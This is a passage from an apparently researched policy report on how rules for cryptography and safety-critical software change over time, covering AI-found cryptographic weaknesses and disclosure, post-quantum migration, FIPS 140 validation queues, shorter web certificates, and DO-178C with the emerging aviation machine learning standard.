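Anthropic published one of them on 30 November. It concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Anthropic found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these problems. Two weeks before publication, it shared the results with several outside cryptographers, who published an assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

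The attack is not practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks on the two standards need far less computation than Anthropic's but are still far out of reach. The new result mainly concerns the effect of making each component of the lattice larger, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size. The cryptographers expect improvements to the attack soon but don't know whether these will make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic has said it is somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

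The findings behind the government's warning are unpublished. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends while it was testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software patch will not remove them. The companies said the findings have nothing to do with the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

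As of 6 December neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that they also had not said whether the findings weaken those algorithms or break them completely. Outside cryptographers have made guesses from the details of NSA's advice, but no official has confirmed any of them.

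NIST expressed confidence after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported, which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice work. Its statement therefore gives little information about the older algorithms that most organisations still use.

### The dispute over limited disclosure

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that urgency without explanation leads people to panic. Johnson describes online rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian worries most that organisations will rush to migrate, which costs more than a planned migration and can bring down important systems. He says the result would probably resemble the year 2000 computer repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST rather than NSA as its public voice.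 He has good reason to prefer NIST, since many cryptographers still distrust NSA after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. He also asks whether NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which outsiders cannot determine.

The companies defend the research and the secrecy. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States could find them too. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. According to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported on 6 December that NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings.

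Some current and former officials have tried to reduce alarm. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

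The companies' case for withholding the methods is strong, because many systems will remain exposed for years and a published attack would help criminals immediately. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. When NIST named Dual_EC_DRBG in 2013, a company could quickly check whether it used the generator. In December 2026 a company has to treat all its older public-key cryptography as suspect, so it cannot tell which systems to fix first. But a name alone could now be a valuable hint to anyone with a capable AI model. Naming Dual_EC_DRBG gave attackers little help in 2013, because the back door was useless without its key.

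Such secrecy may not last long. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, expects that keeping American researchers away from the subject would help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. The agencies could reduce much of the uncertainty by announcing a date for naming the algorithms. Organisations could then plan, and the most exposed would have a head start.

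### Moving to newer algorithms

Schneier also had a more basic objection when he first read NSA's advice. Post-quantum algorithms are relatively new and much less studied than RSA or elliptic curves, so he expected AI systems to find more weaknesses in them than in the old ones. After reading NSA's detailed guidance, he concluded that the agency was probably reacting to a real weakness in older cryptography, but his concern about the replacements still applies.

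Recent history supports him. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition that had survived several years of public review. The attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Anthropic's lattice results are much less serious, but they too came from mathematical structure that designers had added to make the algorithms efficient.

Even so, delaying the transition looks worse than continuing it. CIRG recommends continuing because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break today's systems than to carry out the new lattice attack. The undisclosed findings strengthen the case for continuing, since they affect some current cryptography but not the new standards.

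Users can also reduce the risk by combining an old algorithm with a new one. In this hybrid arrangement, two computers establish a key with both algorithms and mix the results, so an unexpected weakness in one algorithm does not expose the key. This requires more computation. Ivezic notes that NIST's October report confirms a route to federal validation for hybrid key exchange. CIRG also encourages hybrids, and asks NIST to standardise more algorithms that rest on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. This seems right, because a fast emergency change requires an approved alternative that does not share the same weakness. NIST had three such alternatives to Dual_EC_DRBG.

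### Cryptographic agility

Cryptographic agility determines how quickly users can follow this advice. NIST's white paper on the subject, CSWP 39 (2025), applies the idea to protocols, hardware and infrastructure as well as software.

Programmers can build some of this agility into the code. If a program refers to RSA in hundreds of places, someone has to find and rewrite every one to replace it. A more agile program calls a software library to produce a signature, and an administrator sets which algorithm the library uses. Protocols need a similar arrangement, in which each message carries a label for its algorithm and two computers begin a connection by selecting one that both support.

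This flexibility creates a risk, because an attacker who interferes with the computers' opening exchange may be able to make them choose an old algorithm if both still accept it. Operators therefore have to switch off the old algorithm after adding the new one, and an end date gives them a reason to do so.

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of the easiest parts of a system to replace, because a computer can change its random number generator without any change to the computers it communicates with. Replacing a key establishment algorithm is harder, because both ends of a connection must support the new one. Signatures are harder still, because everyone who checks one needs new software and the new signatures are much larger. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, so a device or protocol with a small fixed space for signatures may need a redesign.

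A regulator can publish a new deadline in a day, but organizations can comply only as fast as they can replace the affected component. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft are aiming for 2029. These companies write much of their own software and can update it remotely. A hospital or power company often has to wait for its suppliers, and some of its equipment may have an algorithm built permanently into a chip.

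If NIST brings its 2035 date forward by several years, owners of such equipment will have to replace it early, obtain an exemption or break the rule. NSA's purchasing requirement for 2027 may do as much good as an earlier end date, because it stops agencies from buying more equipment that they would soon have to replace.

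## Approvals that expire: cryptographic modules and web certificates

When NIST brings a deadline forward, somebody still has to find and replace every product that depends on the old algorithm. Approvals that expire avoid much of this work. Suppose that each approval lasts five years and that the approving body applies a new rule from 1 January 2027. The last approvals under the old rule are issued on 31 December 2026, so all of them expire by the end of 2031 without anyone having to revoke them. If manufacturers apply at a steady rate, half of the old approvals will have expired by mid-2029.

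Expiring approvals only work if products have to meet the current rules at each renewal and losing an approval has real consequences. The US government uses them for the cryptographic parts of products it buys. Web browsers use them for the certificates that identify websites, and their version works much faster.

### How NIST validates cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it or generates keys. It can be a software library, a chip inside an encrypted drive or a tamper-resistant box that stores keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under a federal standard called FIPS 140. Under the rules of the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, which NIST runs with Canada's cyber security agency, data encrypted with an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plaintext.

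According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory, which runs each algorithm on set inputs and compares the results with known answers. The laboratory also checks the module and its documentation against the standard and sends a report to the government reviewers. They return comments, and the laboratory and manufacturer revise the submission until the reviewers are satisfied.

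A validated module normally goes on the Active list for five years. For example, the certificate NIST issued in November 2026 for the Go programming language's module expires on 12 November 2031. To get another five years, a manufacturer must meet all the requirements in force when it applies, even if the module has not changed. A company that sells the same module under a new name inherits the original expiry date.

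When a certificate expires, NIST moves the module to a Historical list. Agencies may keep using it in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not put it in new ones. A changed rule therefore applies to new purchases within one certificate lifetime, but an old system can keep its outdated module for as long as it runs. NIST can also revoke a validation, for instance after discovering a security flaw, and agencies must then stop using the module.

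### The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

NIST announced FIPS 140-3 in May 2019 and began accepting modules for it in September 2020. By then it had also announced that it would move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to the Historical list on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) covered the change on the day it took effect.

The replacement took more than seven years, although certificates last only five, because the last five-year period begins only when the approving body stops granting approvals under the old rule. NIST did not fully close FIPS 140-2 to new validations until April 2022. The new standard also uses older requirements, taken from an ISO standard published in 2012.

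When an algorithm loses its approval, NIST can move the affected modules to the Historical list before their certificates expire. On 1 January 2024 it did this to FIPS 140-3 modules that still offered Triple DES encryption as an approved function. It left FIPS 140-2 modules with the same function on the Active list, presumably because their certificates would all expire within three years anyway.

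### Queues for validation

Government review has been the main bottleneck. NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" in September 2020. By February 2024 it had validated only 19 modules under FIPS 140-3, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In a conference talk, Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were available to handle them. The programme issued seven validations that August and September.

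The tracking site sec-certs records how long individual modules wait. A module for Amazon's server hardware waited 329 days for its review to begin and spent at least 377 days in the process, which ended in June 2026, according to the site's *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An Intel module took at least 341 days. These figures exclude the earlier laboratory testing.

The queue is now much shorter. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules, with 13 listed as still waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all from the chip maker SK hynix, had waited between 11 and 16 months, possibly because NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid the fee. The review can still take months. SafeLogic submitted a post-quantum module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and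 the reviewers' comments were still unresolved at the end of November.

These delays could leave some agencies with a deadline to migrate to post-quantum cryptography but no validated product to migrate to. OpenSSL, a widely used software library, added the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025 but did not get a certificate covering them until November 2026, about 19 months later. A buyer whose product has OpenSSL built in must also wait for the manufacturer to adopt the validated version. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm.

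### When a repair costs a module its validation

A certificate covers particular versions of a module. When a manufacturer repairs a security flaw, the repaired version has no certificate until a laboratory has retested it and NIST has accepted the result. Until then, the flawed version is usually still validated and the repaired one officially provides no protection, so an agency must either run software with a known flaw or break the rule.

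NIST has a quicker procedure for such repairs. The laboratory checks only the requirements that the repair affects and runs a reduced set of standard tests, and the manufacturer can ignore most guidance issued since the original validation. Once NIST accepts the repair, it normally withdraws validation from the flawed version. The repaired version still has to wait for validation, though for less time. NIST could let it count as validated for, say, 90 days while the laboratory tests it. A hurried repair could introduce a new flaw, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of leaving a publicly known flaw in place.

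Some critics object to the requirements themselves. Protzenko and Spitters (2024) argue that several of them, including the self-tests a module must run at start-up, bring little or no benefit and discourage the use of cryptographic libraries that are mathematically proved correct. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes a certified YubiKey, a small hardware key for logging in, whose mandatory self-tests made it weaker than the consumer model.

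### Interim certificates and automation

In June 2024 NIST began issuing two-year interim certificates to modules submitted before that year. For these, NIST relies more on the testing laboratory's work and less on its own checks. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by atsec, another testing laboratory, describes the result as reduced assurance and gives a final submission date of 1 December 2024.

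NIST credits the interim option with greatly speeding up its processing, but Lawlor said it had not significantly reduced waiting times. Both could be right if new submissions arrived as fast as NIST cleared old ones. Interim certificates also create more work later, because a manufacturer that wants the full five years must make another submission.

NIST cannot just shorten all its certificates, because it would have to review modules more often and its programme already had a backlog. In April 2026 it had over 1,000 active modules. Renewing 1,000 modules every five years takes about 17 reviews a month, not counting new products. Renewing them every two years would take about 42.

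Automation may help more. Laboratories now submit much of their evidence as structured data, so software can check it for errors and the same information no longer has to be verified in several places. According to atsec, NIST is also working with laboratories and manufacturers to automate more of the test report. NIST planned to review only selected parts of the submission for some simpler modules. It told laboratories in October 2025 that it aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, and judging by the November list, it appears to have come fairly close.

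### Certificate authorities and browsers

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the authorities they trust. If a certificate has expired or comes from an authority that is not on the list, the browser shows a warning that stops most visitors.

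Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary industry body. Browser makers then make these rules a condition of trusting an authority, as Wilson (2025) explains in *Discussion Period Begins*. An authority that breaks the rules can lose its place on browsers' lists of trusted authorities, and most of its business as a result.

### How the browsers ended SHA-1 certificates

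A certificate authority signs a short fingerprint of each certificate. If it computes the fingerprint with SHA-1, an attacker who can produce two certificates with the same fingerprint could get the authority to sign a harmless one, then copy the signature to a fake one for somebody else's website.

The Forum deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, but many sites kept using it. In September 2014 Google announced a schedule of Chrome warnings (*Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1*, Chromium Blog, 2014). From that November, Chrome would no longer show a site as fully trustworthy if it used SHA-1 and had a certificate valid past 1 January 2017. Later versions would display stronger warnings. Because the warnings depended on the expiry date, authorities and site owners had a reason to choose certificates with shorter validity periods even before they gave up SHA-1.

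Certificate authorities were supposed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016. Garron and Benjamin (2015), in *An update on SHA-1 certificates in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would reject any issued after that and would reject the rest by 1 January 2017, the final date Microsoft and Mozilla had also set. In November 2016, Venafi, which sells certificate services, estimated that 35 percent of the web still used SHA-1 certificates, according to Threatpost's *Google Removing SHA-1 Support in Chrome 56* (2016). Google still ended support with Chrome 56 in early 2017.

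That was almost 14 years before NIST's final date for SHA-1. NIST had barred most uses of SHA-1 for creating signatures starting in 2014, but only for federal agencies, while the browsers could enforce their ban on every public website.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would have made the last stage of retiring SHA-1 much easier. If certificates had lasted at most 47 days, every SHA-1 certificate issued in 2015 would have expired by mid-February 2016.

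### The schedule for shorter certificates

The CA/Browser Forum (2019) ballot proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about a year. It argued that shorter lives would limit how long certificate authorities could avoid new rules by backdating certificates, as some had been doing. The authorities voted it down. Apple then imposed a 398-day limit on its own from September 2020, and other browser makers followed.

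The next reduction had much more support. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) proposes a schedule that cuts the limit in three steps and restricts how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. Of the 30 authorities that voted, 25 were in favour and none against (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*).

| Date of issue | Maximum life (days) | Maximum age of domain check at issue (days) | Oldest check behind a valid certificate (days) |
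|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 | 398 | 796 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 | 10 | 57 |

After a rule changes, a certificate issued under the old rule can remain valid for up to the maximum certificate life, which falls from 398 days to 47. The last column adds the age of the domain check to the life of the certificate. Under the old limits, somebody who had sold a domain could hold a valid certificate for it more than two years after the authority last checked who controlled it. From 2029, the maximum will be about eight weeks.

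Each new limit in the schedule applies only to new certificates, and existing ones remain valid until they expire. An authority could still issue a 398-day certificate on 14 March 2026, and browsers will accept it until mid-April 2027, a month after the limit for new certificates drops to 100 days. DigiCert, a large authority, began limiting its certificates to 199 days in February 2026, staying one day below the new 200-day maximum to be safe.

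### Why web certificates change faster

Four browser makers can refuse a non-compliant certificate almost everywhere at once, and the site's owner finds out as soon as visitors see the warning. NIST can remove a module from the Active list but cannot stop it from working, and many agencies will not notice the removal until their next purchase.

Web certificates are also much easier to renew. A program on the server requests a new certificate, proves that it controls the domain and installs the result within minutes. If certificates last 47 days, a site needs about eight a year, which is tedious by hand but easy for software. The authority can work this quickly because it usually checks only control of the domain, whereas a FIPS laboratory examines how a module is built. An approval has to last much longer than it takes to renew. Amazon's module took so long to validate that a one-year certificate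 would have expired before NIST could replace it.

### Objections to short certificates

Small operators have complained about the burden of these changes for years. One commenter on Google's *Gradually sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) expected to replace a large group's three-year certificates twice, because the group's certificate authority was not ready to drop SHA-1. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes a statement from TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained in the 2025 vote, calling the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". In the same statement, TWCA warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption, since browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate.

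The usual reply is that automation costs something to set up but little to run, that several authorities issue certificates free, and that operators have almost four years between the vote and the 47-day limit. This argument is convincing for an ordinary website but weaker for old network equipment on which somebody must install each new certificate by hand. Owners may have to replace such equipment.

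Shorter certificate lifetimes also make sites more dependent on their certificate authority. If every site renewed at the last moment, a week-long outage at an authority would leave about 2 percent of its customers with expired certificates under the 398-day limit, and about 15 percent under the 47-day limit. Sites can avoid most of this risk by renewing early and arranging a second authority.

The objection about private power is harder to answer. Four companies can set rules for almost every website, and neither site owners nor the public have a vote. The Forum publishes its proposals, debates and individual votes, and certificate authorities had several months to discuss the 2025 schedule before voting. But the lack of opposition in that vote is weaker evidence of their support than it seems, because they had known since 2020 that a browser maker could impose a limit without them. Browser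 makers have mostly used their power to improve security, but the ability to cut off unsafe certificate authorities also lets them cut off one they dislike for commercial reasons. A government regulator would have to give reasons that a court could review.

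## DO-178C and its technology supplements

Aviation regulators don't put an end date on approved software, so an airliner can fly for decades with software approved under an edition of the rules that newer aircraft no longer follow. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, rarely changes. Its core text does not depend on any particular programming technique, and separate supplements cover individual techniques. In principle, a committee can write a supplement for a new technique without revising the core text.

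RTCA, a US non-profit where industry and government write aviation standards together, publishes DO-178C. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

### Software levels and objectives

Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft. The worst outcome the software could contribute to sets its level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

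| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries, or a crew close to losing control | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | None |
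| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Each objective specifies what the developer has to show but mostly lets the developer choose how to show it. One objective is that the source code agrees with the detailed specification. A developer can show this through manual review or with an automated tool, but has to keep evidence that an auditor can inspect.

The standard relies on evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked the software because testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe enough. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would have to run the system for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

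### Structural coverage at level A

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose that software lets an aircraft's thrust reversers open only if the wheels are carrying its weight and either the wheels are spinning or the altitude is below ten feet. That decision has three conditions. At level C the tests only have to run each line of code at least once. At level B they also have to make the whole decision come out both ways, which takes two tests. At level A they have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

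| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Below ten feet | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the altitude. The result changes within each pair, which shows that each condition can change the result by itself. Engineers call this level of testing modified condition/decision coverage. It takes at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

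The extra tests catch mistakes that level B testing can miss. If the programmer typed "and" where the specification has "or", a level B developer could test the decision only with every condition true and then with every condition false. The faulty code would pass both of those tests but fail test 1.

Developers have to derive their tests from the specification and then measure how much of the code those tests cover. If some code isn't covered, either a test is missing, the specification is incomplete, or the program contains code that isn't required.

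Complying with DO-178C does not show that the software's specification is right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software followed Boeing's specification when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

### Nineteen years between editions

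RTCA published the first DO-178 in January 1982 and revised it in March 1985 and December 1992. DO-178C followed on 13 December 2011, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

DO-178C replaced DO-178B after 19 years, and for more than half of that time nobody was rewriting the standard. RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee that began meeting in 2005 and took almost seven years to finish. Hundreds of people from manufacturers, suppliers and regulators took part, and because the committee decided by consensus, a determined minority could hold up a change.

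The committee was also reluctant to disturb a text with a good safety record. Manufacturers had built their tools, training and internal procedures around DO-178B, the 1992 edition, and a small change to one objective could force hundreds of companies to revise them. The committee therefore revised the core only modestly, increasing the number of level A objectives from 66 to 71. That restraint seems justified, because the main gaps were in techniques that DO-178B barely covered.

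The FAA acknowledged in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013) that DO-178B did not adequately address some areas and was ambiguous in others. It had therefore filled these gaps one project at a time through issue papers, in which the FAA and an applicant record how a particular project will comply. An issue paper can settle a problem within the life of one project, but it is usually confidential, so the next company may have to negotiate the same point again.

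### How a supplement works

DO-178C has three technology supplements. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers draw a system as a diagram that they can simulate and often turn into code automatically. DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, which organises a program into units that combine data with the operations on them. DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design or program.

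A supplement adds, deletes or modifies objectives in the core, but only for developers who use its technique. They can't use the supplement without the core. A company that generates code from models and also proves properties of the code has to apply both DO-331 and DO-333. At the start of the project, it writes a plan setting out which objectives apply to which parts of the software and how it will meet them.

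A fourth document, DO-330, has a complete set of objectives for qualifying software tools. Qualification matters when a tool replaces work that people would otherwise do or check, because people may not notice if the tool makes a mistake. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels. The strictest applies to tools that could insert an error into level A software, such as a code generator whose output nobody reviews.

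### Replacing tests with a proof

Suppose a function takes two 32-bit numbers and calculates a rudder command, which must be between −20 and +20 degrees. The two inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all, so testers choose a sample that includes extreme values. A proof can cover every combination. The developer writes the limit as a formula, and a program tries to derive the formula from the source code by logic.

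DO-333 allows such a proof to replace tests of the function against its detailed specification, but the developer then has to justify the proof:

- Reviewers have to confirm that the formula means the same as the written specification. A proof of the wrong formula is worthless.
- The method has to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it could be false. It may fail to prove some true properties, because the developer can test those instead.
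- The developer has to list every assumption and justify it. If the proof assumes that an airspeed input never exceeds 500 knots, some other part of the system has to guarantee this.
- A proof about source code does not automatically hold for the program on the aircraft, because the compiler that translates the code could introduce an error. The developer has to show that the translation preserves the property, or analyse the translated program directly.

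Structural coverage also needs a substitute, since a developer who runs no tests has no coverage to measure. DO-333 requires evidence that the proofs fully cover each item of the specification, that the specification is complete, and that the code contains no unused parts or unintended data flows. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code cannot show that the code and the hardware work together.

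The developer usually has to qualify the proof program as well. Under DO-178C, a tool that only automates one check needs the lowest qualification level. If its results also justify skipping other checks on level A or B software, it needs the next level up. The FAA requires companies that want credit for meeting DO-178C to requalify older tools used in this second way.

Replacing tests with proof therefore takes effort. It makes most sense for small, critical functions with precise specifications, especially if the company can reuse the tool and the justification on later projects.

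### How FAA adopts a new edition

FAA's regulations require aircraft systems to perform their intended functions without creating an unacceptable hazard, and leave software methods to guidance. FAA can therefore adopt a new edition of DO-178 without rulemaking. It issues an advisory circular recognising the edition as a means of compliance, a method that the regulator accepts as showing that a legal requirement is met. FDA, by contrast, had to amend a regulation to cite a particular edition of ISO 13485.

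Circulars are not mandatory, and an applicant may propose another method. An applicant that chooses the method in the circular has to follow it fully. In practice, most applicants choose DO-178, since persuading the FAA to accept something else takes time and could fail.

The FAA recognised DO-178B in January 1993, six weeks after RTCA published it. The agency took 19 months to recognise DO-178C, which it did in circular AC 20-115C of July 2013. The later circular had to cover much more, including four companion documents and detailed rules for software approved under three earlier editions.

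FAA can also use a circular to correct the standard between editions. DO-331 lets developers use simulations of a model in place of some reviews. In 2013 FAA told developers who combined simulation with reviews to show that the combination would find every error that reviews alone could find. In its current circular, AC 20-115D of July 2017, FAA instead asks for a detailed justification of how the simulation meets each objective. FAA made that change without waiting for RTCA to revise DO-331.

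### Software approved under earlier editions

FAA has let companies keep using DO-178B, even for new software. In 2013 it recommended that they upgrade, while telling developers who were setting up new processes to use DO-178C. In 2017 it set conditions for continuing with DO-178B:

- The company's process has no known deficiencies.
- The company has already used the process for software in a certified product, at the same level or a higher one.
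- The process and the development tools have not changed significantly.
- If the company uses models, object-oriented programming or formal methods, FAA has already accepted its process for them on an earlier project.
- FAA has likewise accepted its process for any data files that configure the software, or the company sets up a new process for them under DO-178C.
- The company does not describe the software as meeting DO-178C.

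This is a form of grandfathering that protects a company's development process as well as its existing products. The FAA set no end date, so a careful company with a stable process could in principle use the 1992 edition indefinitely. The risk seems small if the process is stable and has a good record. But the arrangement most benefits the companies that change least, and it gives them little reason to learn from whatever the committee improved in 2011.

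Software that a company reuses without changes can keep its original approval in a new aircraft if its level is high enough and its service history is acceptable. The company must look for safety problems in earlier installations and plan how to resolve any that could affect the new one. If it modifies the software, it must first analyse what the change could affect. It can then often make the change under the edition of DO-178 used for the original approval, as long as it has kept the old plans and tools in working order.

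Even software from the 1980s qualifies, although the first two editions had three levels that do not correspond exactly to the present ones. In 2013 the FAA generally accepted level 2 software under the 1985 edition as equivalent to level C, and as level B only if someone had already shown the equivalence. In 2017 it accepted all such software as level B. A grandfathering rule can therefore become more lenient over time, presumably because years of service without serious problems count as evidence.

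### How long the supplements took

Supporters of supplements expect them to arrive faster than a new edition of the core. The first three did not, because RTCA published all of them on the same day as DO-178C. By then engineers had been using the techniques for years:

| Technique | Earlier milestone | Years until the 2011 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based development | 1988: the Airbus A320 enters service, with part of its flight control software specified in graphical diagrams | 23 |
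| Formal methods | 1992: DO-178B mentions them as a possible alternative method | 19 |
| Formal methods | 2006: regulators certify the Airbus A380, for which Airbus replaced some tests with proofs | 5 |
| Object-oriented programming | 2004: FAA and NASA publish a handbook on its use in aircraft | 7 |

The starting points are not equivalent, because a mention in a standard is weaker evidence of industrial use than a certified aircraft, and engineers were using object-oriented programming well before the FAA and NASA wrote a handbook about it. Even by the shortest count, a company waited five years for the supplement and another 19 months for the FAA to recognise it.

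During the wait, Airbus could still use proofs on the A380 by agreeing on the method with its regulators. The delay was therefore less serious than a delay in retiring a broken cipher. Its main drawback was repeated negotiation, which probably discouraged smaller companies that could not afford it.

The 2011 supplements are also a poor test of the mechanism, because the committee had to create the arrangement while revising the core. A supplement started after the core was in place would be a fairer test, but when the FAA updated its circular in 2017, it recognised the same three techniques as in 2013.

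### Why machine learning does not fit DO-178C

Machine learning is the largest new software technique since 2011. Training on examples sets the thousands or millions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why DO-178C's objectives work badly for machine learning. Nobody can trace an individual weight to an item in a specification. A neural network also uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so one test can achieve 100 percent structural coverage, which makes the measure almost meaningless.

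SAE International, a standards body for aerospace and vehicle engineers, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. EUROCAE wanted the committee to publish a first report on the gaps in existing standards within six months. SAE published the report in April 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee then began writing a full standard, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324.

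The machine learning standard is separate from DO-178C rather than a supplement to it, because machine learning affects the design of whole systems and hardware as well as software. The standard is also meant for air traffic control equipment on the ground. It adds a stage between system design and the writing of ordinary software. In that stage, developers specify what the model should do, collect and check the data, train the model and test it on data it has not seen. They then turn the trained model into conventional software or hardware, to which DO-178C and its hardware equivalent apply unchanged. Finally, they check that the model still performs as it did in training, since it may behave slightly differently on an aircraft's smaller computer.

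The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, will have to wait for a second edition.

The amount of testing required helps explain the cap at level C. Under FAA guidance for large aeroplanes, a major failure, the kind associated with level C, should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible in simulation if the simulation is realistic. Demonstrating the required rate for a hazardous failure, the kind associated with level B, takes about 30 million. A limit that keeps testing useful is sensible when nobody yet knows how much confidence to place in the development process.

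### A standard that is still a draft

The committee has worked much as the DO-178C committee did. About 40 people attended its 24th plenary meeting in person in December 2023, and more than 100 joined online, to discuss draft 5B, as SAE Update (2024) reported. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was working from draft 7 and planned a second ballot for March 2026.

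The target publication date for ED-324 has moved back repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, but by August the committee's target was June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning were due in mid-2027.

If the committee meets its latest target, the first edition will have taken about seven years, roughly as long as DO-178C, so writing a new document alongside the core one has saved little time. The work was slow because experts had to agree on what counts as adequate evidence for a new technique, and a supplement would have needed the same agreement.

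### What FAA and EASA do meanwhile

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written its own guidance ahead of the standard. It published a first roadmap for AI in 2020 and a second in May 2023, and has developed the details in a series of concept papers. The papers classify applications by how much the system does without a person:

- At level 1, AI assists people, for example by helping them to analyse information.
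- At level 2, it takes some decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels describe autonomy, whereas DO-178C's levels describe the consequences of failure, so a highly autonomous system could still have a low software level.

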